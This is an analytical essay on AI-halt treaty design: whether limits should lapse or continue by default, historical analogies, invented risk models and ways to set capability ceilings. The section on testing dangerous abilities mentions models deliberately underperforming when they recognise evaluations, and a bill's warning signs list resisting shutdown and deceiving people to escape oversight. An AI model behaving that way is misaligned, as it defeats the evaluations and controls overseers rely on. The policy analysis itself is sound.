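If a treaty has no rule about its end, international law partly fills the gap. Finke cites the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 54, the parties can end a treaty by following its own terms or by unanimous consent. Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no exit provision unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. By default, then, the treaty continues. Article 62 makes a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the most likely example would be a country outside the agreement gaining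 a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Such a treaty exists partly to prevent that danger, so members should state in the text that they foresee it and what they would do.

### How a temporary halt becomes permanent

A halt can become permanent without anyone choosing that. This requires that a single government can veto any relaxation of the limits, and that nobody can certify that the exit condition has been met, so that government always has a respectable reason to refuse. Permanence is more likely if somebody gains from the halt, as states behind in AI and the project's own staff would. The staff might also be the people best placed to judge the tests for lifting the limits.

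The commercial whaling moratorium is the usual example of continuation by default. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, and set catch limits of zero from the 1985/86 season. Paragraph 10(e) of the Commission's rules required it to assess the effect on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits. The moratorium is still in force. Lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter of the voting members can keep it in place.

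The scientists did much of what the clause asked of them by working out a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But the Commission wanted an inspection scheme before anyone used the method, and the members never agreed on one. The clause obliged members only to consider a change, so even a good scientific answer did not trigger one. An AI treaty that told its members to "consider" raising the ceiling once alignment research matured would likewise not require them to raise it, which they may or may not see as a defect.

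Whaling is weaker evidence about vetoes than it looks. In 2018 Japan proposed to reopen commercial whaling and make the rules easier to amend, and lost by 41 votes to 27. Most members opposed commercial whaling by then, so a simple majority rule would not have ended the moratorium either. The moratorium also did not stop all commercial whaling. Norway had lodged a formal objection, which the convention allows, and resumed whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019. Most whales can stay protected even if a few countries hunt them, but one country training AI above the ceiling might be enough to defeat an AI treaty. The economic pressure to end an AI halt would also be far greater, since few countries have much demand for whale meat.

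Members of the World Health Organization have repeatedly postponed destroying the last known stocks of smallpox virus, which are held in one American and one Russian laboratory. The organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In 1996 its governing body, the World Health Assembly, recommended destroying the stocks on 30 June 1999, after a further decision by the Assembly. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep them until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended this again for research on vaccines, drugs and tests, and replaced the date with a condition that the research had gone far enough for a consensus on when to destroy the virus. The Assembly returned to the question in 2011 and 2014 without setting a date.

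The Assembly normally works by consensus, so it was hard to override objections from the United States and Russia, and only they could destroy the vials they held. As custodians, they could always name some research that still needed the virus. In an exclusive AI project, the custodians would be the staff and the leading member states, and their requests for a little more time would be just as hard to refute. But the virus stayed the same during the debate, and the laboratories could keep it indefinitely at little cost, whereas an AI ceiling would get harder to hold each year as methods improved. The smallpox custodians also wanted to continue their research, while an AI project's custodians might be the first to want the ceiling raised.

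The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, made it permanent by an open decision. The treaty entered into force in 1970 with a 25-year term, because some states without nuclear weapons had refused to bind themselves indefinitely. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties and with no state holding a veto, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Ending the treaty was not an option. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a formal vote, since a majority plainly favored that.

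States without nuclear weapons used the 1995 deadline for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to bargain. Alongside the extension, they obtained a stronger review process, a commitment to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution on the Middle East. They could use the deadline only once, because the extension was indefinite. States outside the inner circle of an AI project might likewise accept a fixed term so that they could later trade renewal for a larger share of the benefits.

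A majority of states probably could not extend an AI treaty as one did the NPT in 1995. All five recognised nuclear powers wanted the NPT to continue, so the conference never had to overrule any of them. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China have vetoes, and a hundred smaller states that wanted to keep the limits could not outvote either one. The NPT also left its members free to use nuclear power, while a capability ceiling would deny states some of the most valuable uses of AI.

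### How a fixed date forces opening

Under a lapse rule, a government that wants to open up AI development need only refuse renewal. Developers who expect a lapse will prepare for it. Finke notes that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and that one frontier facility was built in about four. A company that expected a five-year agreement to lapse would start building in year four, or earlier if it had to order chips and power in advance.

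The buildings and chips might be legal, because the plans let people keep using existing AI. For example, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could serve ordinary customers until the agreement expires. At full theoretical speed, these chips perform about 10^20 operations a second, so they would pass the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit in under three hours. A real training run would be less efficient, and planning it would take much longer. Still, inspectors who counted only illegal training runs would find no violation before the agreement expired.

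Rival governments would see the data centres going up and could not be sure whether the other side was preparing to race or only insuring itself against a race, so each would have reason to prepare too. By the final year, a government that had favoured holding might have spent so much on preparations that it preferred opening to another short extension. Finke adds that everyone who wants to influence the decision could organise around the expiry date. He thinks the limits might have to be tightened as that date approached, which would make them harder to enforce at the worst time.

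Kokotajlo and his co-authors have a remedy for part of this. In *Executive summary*, the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 explains that Plan A has each power build its data centres within easy reach of the other's military, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal dissolved, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Both sides would then begin the race with much less computing power. Thomas Larsen, one of the co-authors, thinks building so many data centres is a good idea only if this destruction and the inspections are reliable and scaling quickly has large benefits. Chips that survived the end of the deal would make the race faster.

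The two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties are the best-known test of expiry dates. START, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, entered into force in December 1994 for 15 years. Article XVII required the parties to meet at least a year before the treaty expired to consider a five-year extension. They let it lapse in December 2009 while they negotiated a replacement. American monitors left the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, and on-site inspections stopped for 14 months. Neither side rushed to rebuild its arsenal, and the two presidents promised to keep acting in the spirit of the treaty.

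New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and its Article XIV allowed an extension of no more than five. The American and Russian governments completed the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired and two weeks after a new American president took office. The treaty allowed no second extension, so when the extra five years ran out in February 2026, the two governments would have needed a new agreement or an amendment to continue. Finke's single two-year extension would leave his parties in the same position in year seven.

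Either side could effectively block renewal of either treaty, yet together the two treaties limited nuclear forces for about 30 years. A lapse rule can therefore work for decades while both governments want the limits. Plan A is less optimistic, saying that a full halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", as quoted by hardlyworking1, and that the best version would acknowledge from the start that it will end.

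START's expiry is less useful for judging how dangerous the first months after an AI treaty lapsed would be. When START expired, the United States and Russia could each still deter an attack, and neither could gain a decisive advantage by adding warheads during the 14 months before New START took effect. Adding warheads is also slow, expensive and unprofitable. Companies, by contrast, would want to train more capable AI even if no government ordered it, and an early lead might be decisive if AI systems sped up AI research.

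### The same deadlock under both rules

Suppose two governments, A and B, start an exclusive project on 1 January 2030 with a 20-year term. The project may not pass the ceiling until both certify a method of alignment, and nobody else may pass it at all. By 2049 no method has qualified. A wants to keep the ceiling in place. B thinks a covert project somewhere will soon succeed, and wants to let the exclusive project pass the ceiling while the members still control development. Neither will change its mind.

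If the limits continue by default after 1 January 2050, A can keep the ceiling in place by voting against B's proposal to raise it, so A has little reason to compromise. B can comply, hold up the budget to press its case, cheat, or withdraw from the agreement. The greatest risk to the regime then comes from a frustrated member, and A may not know when B is about to act.

If the limits lapse by default, A has to propose a renewal, and B votes no. A then has to offer B something, such as a larger share of the project's products or a slightly higher ceiling, but B has little reason to accept. Companies in both countries began preparing in 2048. At midnight the ceiling and the monopoly both end, starting a race open to everyone, which is more than B wanted. A still thinks racing could be catastrophic, but it may join because it fears B will win.

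In both cases, one government votes to hold and the other to open. To see how much the default matters over several terms, suppose the two governments vote every five years, and each has an 80% chance of wanting to hold at each vote, independently of the other and of its earlier votes. Both want to hold 64% of the time, both want to open 4% of the time, and they disagree the other 32%. Limits that continue by default end only if both want to open, so they have a 4% chance of ending at each vote, compared with 36% for limits that lapse unless both want to hold.

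| Years | Continue by default | Continue by default, with a 10% chance of breakdown after each disagreement | Lapse by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 86% | 41% |
| 20 | 85% | 74% | 17% |
| 50 | 66% | 47% | 1% |

*Chance that the limits are still in force after the vote at the end of each period, in the invented example.*

The table exaggerates the difference over long periods, because governments do not form a fresh opinion every five years. If each government settled its view at the first vote and never changed it, limits that lapse by default would have a 64% chance of surviving indefinitely, and limits that continue by default a 96% chance, leaving aside any breakdown. If the two governments always agreed, the default would make no difference.

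Adding members with vetoes makes the default outcome more likely. If five members each independently have an 80% chance of wanting to hold, all five would vote to renew only 33% of the time and to open about once in 3,000 votes. A state that wins a veto in the negotiations can block whatever change the default requires a vote for, but the veto doesn't help it bring that change about.

The 10% chance of breakdown may be much too low. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's own writers put the chance of their agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. In the invented example, limits that continue by default would reach that figure only if about three in four disagreements led to a breakdown. They would then have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years, against 17% for limits that lapse by default.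 A continuation clause adds fairly little to an agreement that fragile, and its members would still lose the warning that a fixed expiry date gives them.

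## Whether to open without a solution

The default rule determines whether government A or B gets its way, but not which has the better argument. Members who have no proof of alignment and expect none soon can hold at the ceiling, let the project alone build systems above it, or end exclusivity so that any company or government may build such systems.

### The case for holding

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they want an open-ended halt. They point to the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, give up America's lead and create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think racing creates more.

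Carlsmith notes that some people oppose restraint yet admit that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only by slowing AI down. He writes that their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments to build the ability to stop AI development if they get stronger evidence that they must. A working exclusive project already has that ability. Carlsmith is less sure how long it would last, because governments can monitor chips far more easily than research, and the few chips that escape control become more useful as methods improve.

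Holding also leaves the other two courses available, whereas members who open and fail cannot go back. But governments can lose the ability to hold. The paper *The Closing Window* lists the spread of hardware, continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely causes.

### The case for letting the project go ahead alone

The case for opening starts from doubt that treaties will last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander lists the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years, among arms-control agreements that decayed. He thinks that if the parties to an AI deal did nothing for 50 years, it would probably fall apart and leave everyone back where they started. Plan A also predicts that a full halt would collapse. As hardlyworking1 explains, its concern is that the race might then resume at a worse moment in world politics, and that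 a covert project would be more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasted.

If they are right, the members cannot permanently prevent superintelligence, so they can only choose between building it now, through one careful project with no rivals, and leaving several frightened governments to race for it later. The MIRI researchers concede part of this by accepting that a covert project might force leaders to consider building superintelligence themselves.

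Opening might also restart safety research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at an ordinary pace, and then an indefinite period of very slow progress on fundamental work. A project that had spent 20 years under the same ceiling would be deep in that last period. If the members raised the ceiling a little, its researchers would have a new kind of system to study and might get another burst of progress.

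Alexander's argument is weaker than it sounds, because his examples are all agreements that at least one party had a strong reason to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, and the whaling moratorium for about 40 years. Members would be more tempted to leave an AI halt than either of these, so the arms-control record is still the better guide, but it suggests only that a halt would probably fail, not that it must.

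The burst of safety research also carries a risk, because researchers cannot study a system above the ceiling without first creating it, and that system could escape.

The AI Futures Project does not conclude that people should gamble if alignment stays unsolved, since Plan A would let the pause continue. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and accepts it because he thinks every alternative is worse. His estimate is for a world where expert-level AIs do alignment research for years with a fair chance of success, so members whose researchers had already failed for decades should expect a higher risk.

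### The case for ending exclusivity

A single project that controlled a superintelligence would give whoever ran it enormous power, which is an argument for many people having the technology if anyone is going to build it. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that many versions of it concentrate power and centralise AI development. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, and wants companies to publish their research so that others can catch up. He points out that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics, whereas a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States.

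The argument assumes that the system obeys somebody. If nobody can align a superintelligence, its owner gains no lasting power from it, and more developers means more chances for one to lose control. If each developer independently had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, two developers would have a 51% chance of causing at least one, and five would have an 83% chance. Real developers would use similar methods and tend to fail for the same reasons, so the increase would be smaller, but competition would make each of them less careful.

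Ending exclusivity therefore makes most sense in two situations. In the first, an alignment method probably works but some member will never accept the proof, so the main danger is what the project's owners would do with an obedient system. In the second, the ban on outsiders has already failed in practice, and keeping it would stop only the careful developers.

### How much risk holding carries

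Members who compare holding with opening need to combine the chance of a collapse with the damage it would do. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that opening deliberately, with the project alone going past the ceiling, carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that a collapse and the race after it carry a 50% risk. While the members hold, the regime has the same chance, h, of collapsing each year, and nothing else can go wrong. The risk from holding for t years is then:

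risk = 0.5 × (1 − (1 − h)^t)

If h, the regime's annual chance of collapse, is 1%, the regime has a 0.99^50, or 60.5%, chance of lasting 50 years and a 39.5% chance of collapsing. Half of that 39.5% gives a 50-year risk of about 20%, which is lower than the 30% risk of opening. If h is 3%, the 50-year risk is 39%, so opening is safer.

| Annual chance of collapse | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 200 years |
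|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 32% | 43% |
| 1.8% | 30% | 42% | 49% |
| 3% | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| 2%, halving every decade | 16% | 17% | 17% |

*Risk of catastrophe from holding, in the invented example. Opening carries a 30% risk.*

Over 50 years, the two courses are equally risky when the annual chance of collapse is about 1.8%. This break-even point depends on how much worse a race would be than a deliberate opening. If a collapse carried a 70% risk instead of 50%, the break-even point would fall to 1.1%, because the members would have more reason to open before a collapse. If instead deliberate opening carried only a 10% risk, it would fall to 0.4%.

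The answer is different for very pessimistic members. If they think a deliberate opening has a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe and a race has a 99% chance, they should hold for 50 years unless the annual chance of collapse is above 6.2%. At that rate, the regime would have only an even chance of lasting 11 years. Members who think the project would do no better than a race should never open just to avoid a race. This explains much of the disagreement between MIRI and the AI Futures Project, since Soares and his colleagues at MIRI expect even a careful project to fail at alignment.

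By contrast, Plan A gives its own agreement a 48% chance of failing within ten years, or about 6.3% a year. At that rate, it would have a 96% chance of failing within 50 years. If every such failure led to a race, holding would be nearly as dangerous as racing from the start.

### An indefinite regime has to improve with age

If the regime has a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, the risk from holding passes the 30% risk from opening after about 91 years. It then approaches 50%, because a regime with any fixed annual chance of collapse will eventually collapse. Members who plan to hold for 20 years can accept a 1% annual chance, but members who plan to hold forever cannot accept any constant chance.

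In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the chance of collapse halves every decade. The yearly chances then add up to a finite total, and even a regime with no end date has only about a one in three chance of ever collapsing. An indefinite halt can therefore be safer than opening, but the members need some reason to expect the regime to become more stable as it ages. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the Plan A scenario, quotes a passage that suggests one, in which reliable lie detectors make cheating so difficult that anyone who refuses a test needs an excuse.

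A collapse could also become more dangerous as the deal ages. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A pauses software while the world goes on building chips. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If the deal then failed, that hardware would speed up the race that the deal was meant to prevent. In the invented example, the 50% risk from a collapse would rise with time unless Plan A's remedy of destroying the new data centres worked.

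The other argument for waiting is that it makes opening safer. Suppose members intend to open eventually. With a 1% annual chance of collapse, waiting a year adds 0.2 percentage points to their risk, which is 1% of the difference between the 50% risk after a collapse and the 30% risk of opening. They should wait only if the risk of opening falls by more than that during the year. At a 3% chance of collapse, it has to fall by more than 0.6 points. If they wait 50 years at 1% and the risk of opening is still 30%, their total risk is 38%, compared with 30% if they had opened at the start. The risk of opening would have to fall to 17% by then for waiting to be no riskier than opening at the start.

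Holding can also end in catastrophe without a collapse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running a model of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes only the danger of advancing. Gan uses an example limit from the AI Futures Project of 1% existential risk per company per month. That could be tolerable during a short transition, but over ten years it would add up to a 70% chance of catastrophe for a single company. Keeping the total below 5% over 50 years would require a monthly risk under 0.009%, more than 100 times lower. A limit that is safe enough for a two-year pause may therefore be far too high for an indefinite one.

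Gan's main result also depends on productive safety research, which the members may not have. In his scenario, a company that develops at full speed has a 75% chance of permanently losing control, against 8% if it does the safety research first and then follows the same development schedule. The strongest model is about 57 times too dangerous for the monthly risk limit, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power on safety research, or about 17 months in total. If the true productivity is below 57% of that assumption, a company that has to finish within 30 months to stay ahead of a rival cannot meet both the deadline and the risk limit. If alignment research produces nothing, no schedule can meet both.

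### Whether another decade is worth it

Waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice available until more is known. In the earlier invented example about research progress, members still had a 19% chance of finding a solution in the next decade after 20 years without success, and a 7% chance after 40 years. Suppose a solution would reduce the risk of opening from 30% to 5%, and the members will open in ten years either way. With a 1% annual chance of collapse, the regime has a 9.6% chance of collapsing before then.

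After 20 years without a solution, waiting another decade gives a total risk of 27.6%, against 30% for opening immediately, so the members should wait. After 40 years, waiting another decade gives 30.3%, so they should open. Opening becomes the better choice once the chance of a solution in the next decade falls below about 8.5%. If the annual chance of collapse is 3%, they should open even in year 20, because waiting would raise the total risk to 31.7%.

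These differences are small, and a slightly different guess at any input would reverse them. The direction is more reliable, but it matters only to members determined to open eventually.

### What people lose while they wait

The example so far has counted only catastrophes. Bostrom objects that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 3.1 billion people would die during a 50-year hold, though nobody knows how many of those deaths superintelligence could prevent. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease than like Russian roulette.

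He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that people died mostly from accidents and violence, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase expected life if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%. This cutoff depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be about 33%.

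Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Call the initial risk p₀, the yearly death rate before launch m₀ (1/40) and the death rate after a successful launch m₁ (1/1,400). Safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r. The launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best date is now. These are the results for two starting risks:

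| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay, 30% initial risk | Best delay, 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 18 years |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

The top row represents an exclusive project whose alignment research has stopped producing results. If waiting doesn't make a launch safer, the best choice under this formula is to launch at once, even at an 80% risk, and never launching is best only if the risk is above 97%. Members who had given up hope of a solution would therefore have the least reason to wait. MIRI takes the opposite position, that an unsolved problem is the reason to hold off.

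Bostrom adds complications that mostly shorten or lengthen the delay by a few years. Discounting future years at 3% a year favours later launches, unless life after launch would be far better as well as longer. Risk aversion also favours later launches, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom then models repeated safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In this model, the best launch date depends on the results, so the developer launches early if the system does well and waits if it keeps failing. However, these tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

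Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones on a similar choice, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that the extinction risk is 1% a year, and that people at today's income value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The planner should stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year then offsets the 10% gain in consumption.

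If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner reaches that point after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% cumulative risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1, extra consumption loses its value faster, and the planner stops after four and a half years, at a 4.4% risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on a parameter that economists still dispute. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because they are then risking lives to save lives rather than to gain goods.

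Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell ask whether growth itself makes catastrophe more likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their recent formula for the extinction rate:

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

Here m̃ is a constant, C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. If ε = 1 and β = 2, a tenfold rise in C multiplies the risk by ten, but cutting x from 1 to 0.3 multiplies it by 0.09, so together they reduce the risk slightly. As societies become richer, they value survival more and give up more consumption for it, so the risk first rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after an economic theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth raises the annual risk but can shorten the dangerous period, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological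 Risk* (2023) points out.

This is an argument for speed only if spending on safety reduces the risk. If β is close to zero, as it would be for AI risk if alignment research never worked, giving up consumption does not reduce the risk, which rises with growth. Even if spending works, the risk falls only if governments coordinate well enough to give up the consumption, which an exclusive project might help them do. The model therefore gives more reason for optimism about engineered viruses, where spending on protection probably works, than about misaligned AI.

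Those other dangers are another reason not to hold. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the risk from future technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology at about 8%, close to its 10% estimate for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from these dangers, so it matters which arrives first. People who face the other dangers and then AI run a total risk of about 17%, while people who face AI first and survive might avoid the other dangers. On those figures, waiting through the other dangers is worthwhile only if it cuts AI risk from 10% to about 2%. If the risk of opening is 30%, as in the invented example, waiting has to cut it to about 24%. Alexander reasons in the same way. He expects AI risk to fall with delay while the risks of war, engineered pandemics and political decay rise, and he thinks the two would become equal after decades rather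 than centuries.

Alexander's conclusion depends on the AI risk continuing to fall. If that risk stays at 30%, rising outside dangers are a reason to open earlier. But a halt can also reduce some of these dangers, because people could not use more capable AI to design weapons.

### Whether only existing people count

Bostrom's formula counts only the life-years of people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, and offers it as one part of a more complicated one. He had planned a second analysis that counted future generations, but left it for later and says he might never write it.

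If future generations count, extinction is far worse than delay, because it would prevent all future lives, while a century's delay would lose only a small part of a very long future. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The 170,000 deaths a day still matter, but they no longer settle whether to open. A project that could cut the risk of opening from 30% to 29% by waiting another 50 years should wait, if the regime could be trusted to last and other dangers did not grow.

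Deploying a risky AGI looks better to someone who counts only existing people, and especially to someone who counts only themselves. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish actors should accept larger risks. He also concludes that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk, because a technique could lead someone who previously refused the gamble to take it.

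The members of an exclusive project would also disagree because of differences in age and wealth. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people gain more from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he thinks they still have slightly fewer years left than people in rich ones. So the governments with vetoes, which would probably be rich or powerful, might have the weakest reasons to hurry, though their sick and elderly citizens might want an earlier launch.

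The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the whole approach. His *Full speed ahead* classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationist and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström is older than most people alive, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be relatively impatient for AGI, but he is more afraid that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, though his preferred summary is to move quickly to AGI and pause briefly before deploying it. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including a backlash, secret projects and a build-up of unused computing power.

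### Whether never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe

In the invented example, holding forever was worth as much as opening successfully. Many writers on existential risk would reject that, because they count the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives.

The size of the loss can go into the example as a number v, the value of a future without superintelligence as a fraction of a future with an aligned one. Opening deliberately has a 70% chance of the better future. Suppose the members hold indefinitely and the chance of collapse starts at 2% and halves each decade. The regime then survives 67% of the time, and in the other 33% half the races end well. The members should hold if:

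0.67 × v + 0.33 × 0.5 > 0.70

For them, holding is better only if v is above about 0.8. If a future without superintelligence would be only half as good, they should open, even though holding carries a much lower risk of catastrophe. The pessimists who put the risks at 95% and 99% should hold unless v is below about 0.07. On Bostrom's count of existing people's life-years, v is 40/1,400, or about 0.03, so even these pessimists would open.

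Those who think v is low point to what superintelligence might make possible. Bostrom's list includes cures for all diseases, an end to ageing, and help in preventing wars and countering new weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the strongest opponents of building it now, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it after a very long delay, with the help of genetically enhanced researchers. For them, holding is a way of reaching superintelligence safely, and a permanent halt would be a failure, though much better than extinction.

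The opposing view is that people can get much of this value without superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks freezing AI at its present level would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. In Plan A, AI at the level of top human experts makes people very rich and cures various diseases while the ceiling is in place. Much of what people care about, such as their families and how they govern themselves, may not need more capable AI. People could also reject the premise that a future must use all its potential to be good, just as few parents think their child's life is a catastrophe because it could have been longer or richer.

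Unlike extinction, a halt can also be reversed. Each generation could choose to open, so never opening would take a very long series of separate decisions. Bostrom doubts that this protects people as much as it seems to. The people who decide may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and when the date they chose arrives, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Competition would normally stop such procrastination, he says, but procrastination is more of a concern when a single dominant actor or a coordinated international body controls the timing, and an exclusive project would be such a body.

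The members can reduce the harm of holding without settling this dispute. Bostrom calculates that if medicine could slow ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, existing people would face less risk of death over a 50-year wait than they now face over a ten-year wait. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, when safety research had made the risk very small. He thinks such medical progress could come from narrower AI, or without any AI. Members who want to hold have a strong reason to fund medical research and to allow medical AI under the ceiling, because curing diseases weakens the case for opening.

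## Where to set a capability ceiling, and when to raise it

Members who decide to hold but want to keep medical AI have to specify exactly what they are forbidding. They need a unit for measuring AI, a maximum level, and a rule for raising it. The ceiling also applies to the exclusive project, so these choices determine what its own researchers may build.

### Counting computation

The MIRI draft sets its limits by training compute, with monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP and a ban at 10^24. Compute limits have the big advantage that governments can apply them before a system exists, because developers know roughly how many operations a planned run will take. Scher and colleagues think this matters because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. Once a system exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control every computer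 that might run it.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full theoretical speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the monitored range fairly easily, but would struggle to exceed the limit set by the ban.

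Developers can get around a limit on training computation by using more computation when the model runs. Reasoning models do better when they use more computation to work through a problem before answering. The physicist Anthony Aguirre therefore proposes limiting both kinds in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap the total computation behind any output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed of a running system at 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. He thinks the security hardware in AI chips could enforce these limits. For example, a regulator could license a chip for a set number of operations, after which it would stop.

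A FLOP limit needs regular cuts, but they can't always follow a smooth schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Anthropic also expects FLOP thresholds to become outdated. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company proposed in June 2026 to regulate models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, review the figure every year, and eventually replace it with thresholds based on capability.

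### Testing for dangerous abilities

The members fear certain capabilities, so the most direct ceiling is a list of them. The list might include self-replication, which is a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without help. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the United States Congress, takes this approach. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

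The bill also covers some earlier warning signs, which Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists as substantially speeding up AI research, breaking into protected infrastructure, resisting shutdown, helping people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, improving itself without help, and deceiving people to escape oversight. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

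Evaluators can only run such tests on a system that already exists, so testing lacks the main advantage of counting computation. A system may also score below its real ability. Developers have usually wanted high benchmark scores, but under a ceiling they benefit from low ones. A developer could train a model to fail the dangerous tasks, or could make little effort to bring out its full abilities. The model might also underperform without being trained to, if it recognises the test.

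Tests also become outdated quickly. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, wrote that AI had matched people on many recent benchmarks much faster than anyone expected, including on science questions that take human experts hours. He doubted that anyone could still make a benchmark that would last. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. For more than a year, OpenAI had been testing its models partly on unsolved mathematical problems.

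A saturated test, one that every leading model passes, can't show which model is best, but it can still show that a model is above a fixed ceiling, provided the developer did not train it on the answers. Saturation is a much bigger problem when the members want to raise the ceiling, because they then need to know how far above the old one a new system is.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

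Aguirre would judge a system by three properties together: autonomy (how far it can act without people), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do), and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems high on all three. A capable and general system that only answers questions lacks autonomy, a self-driving car lacks generality, and a simple personal assistant lacks intelligence, so each would face lighter rules.

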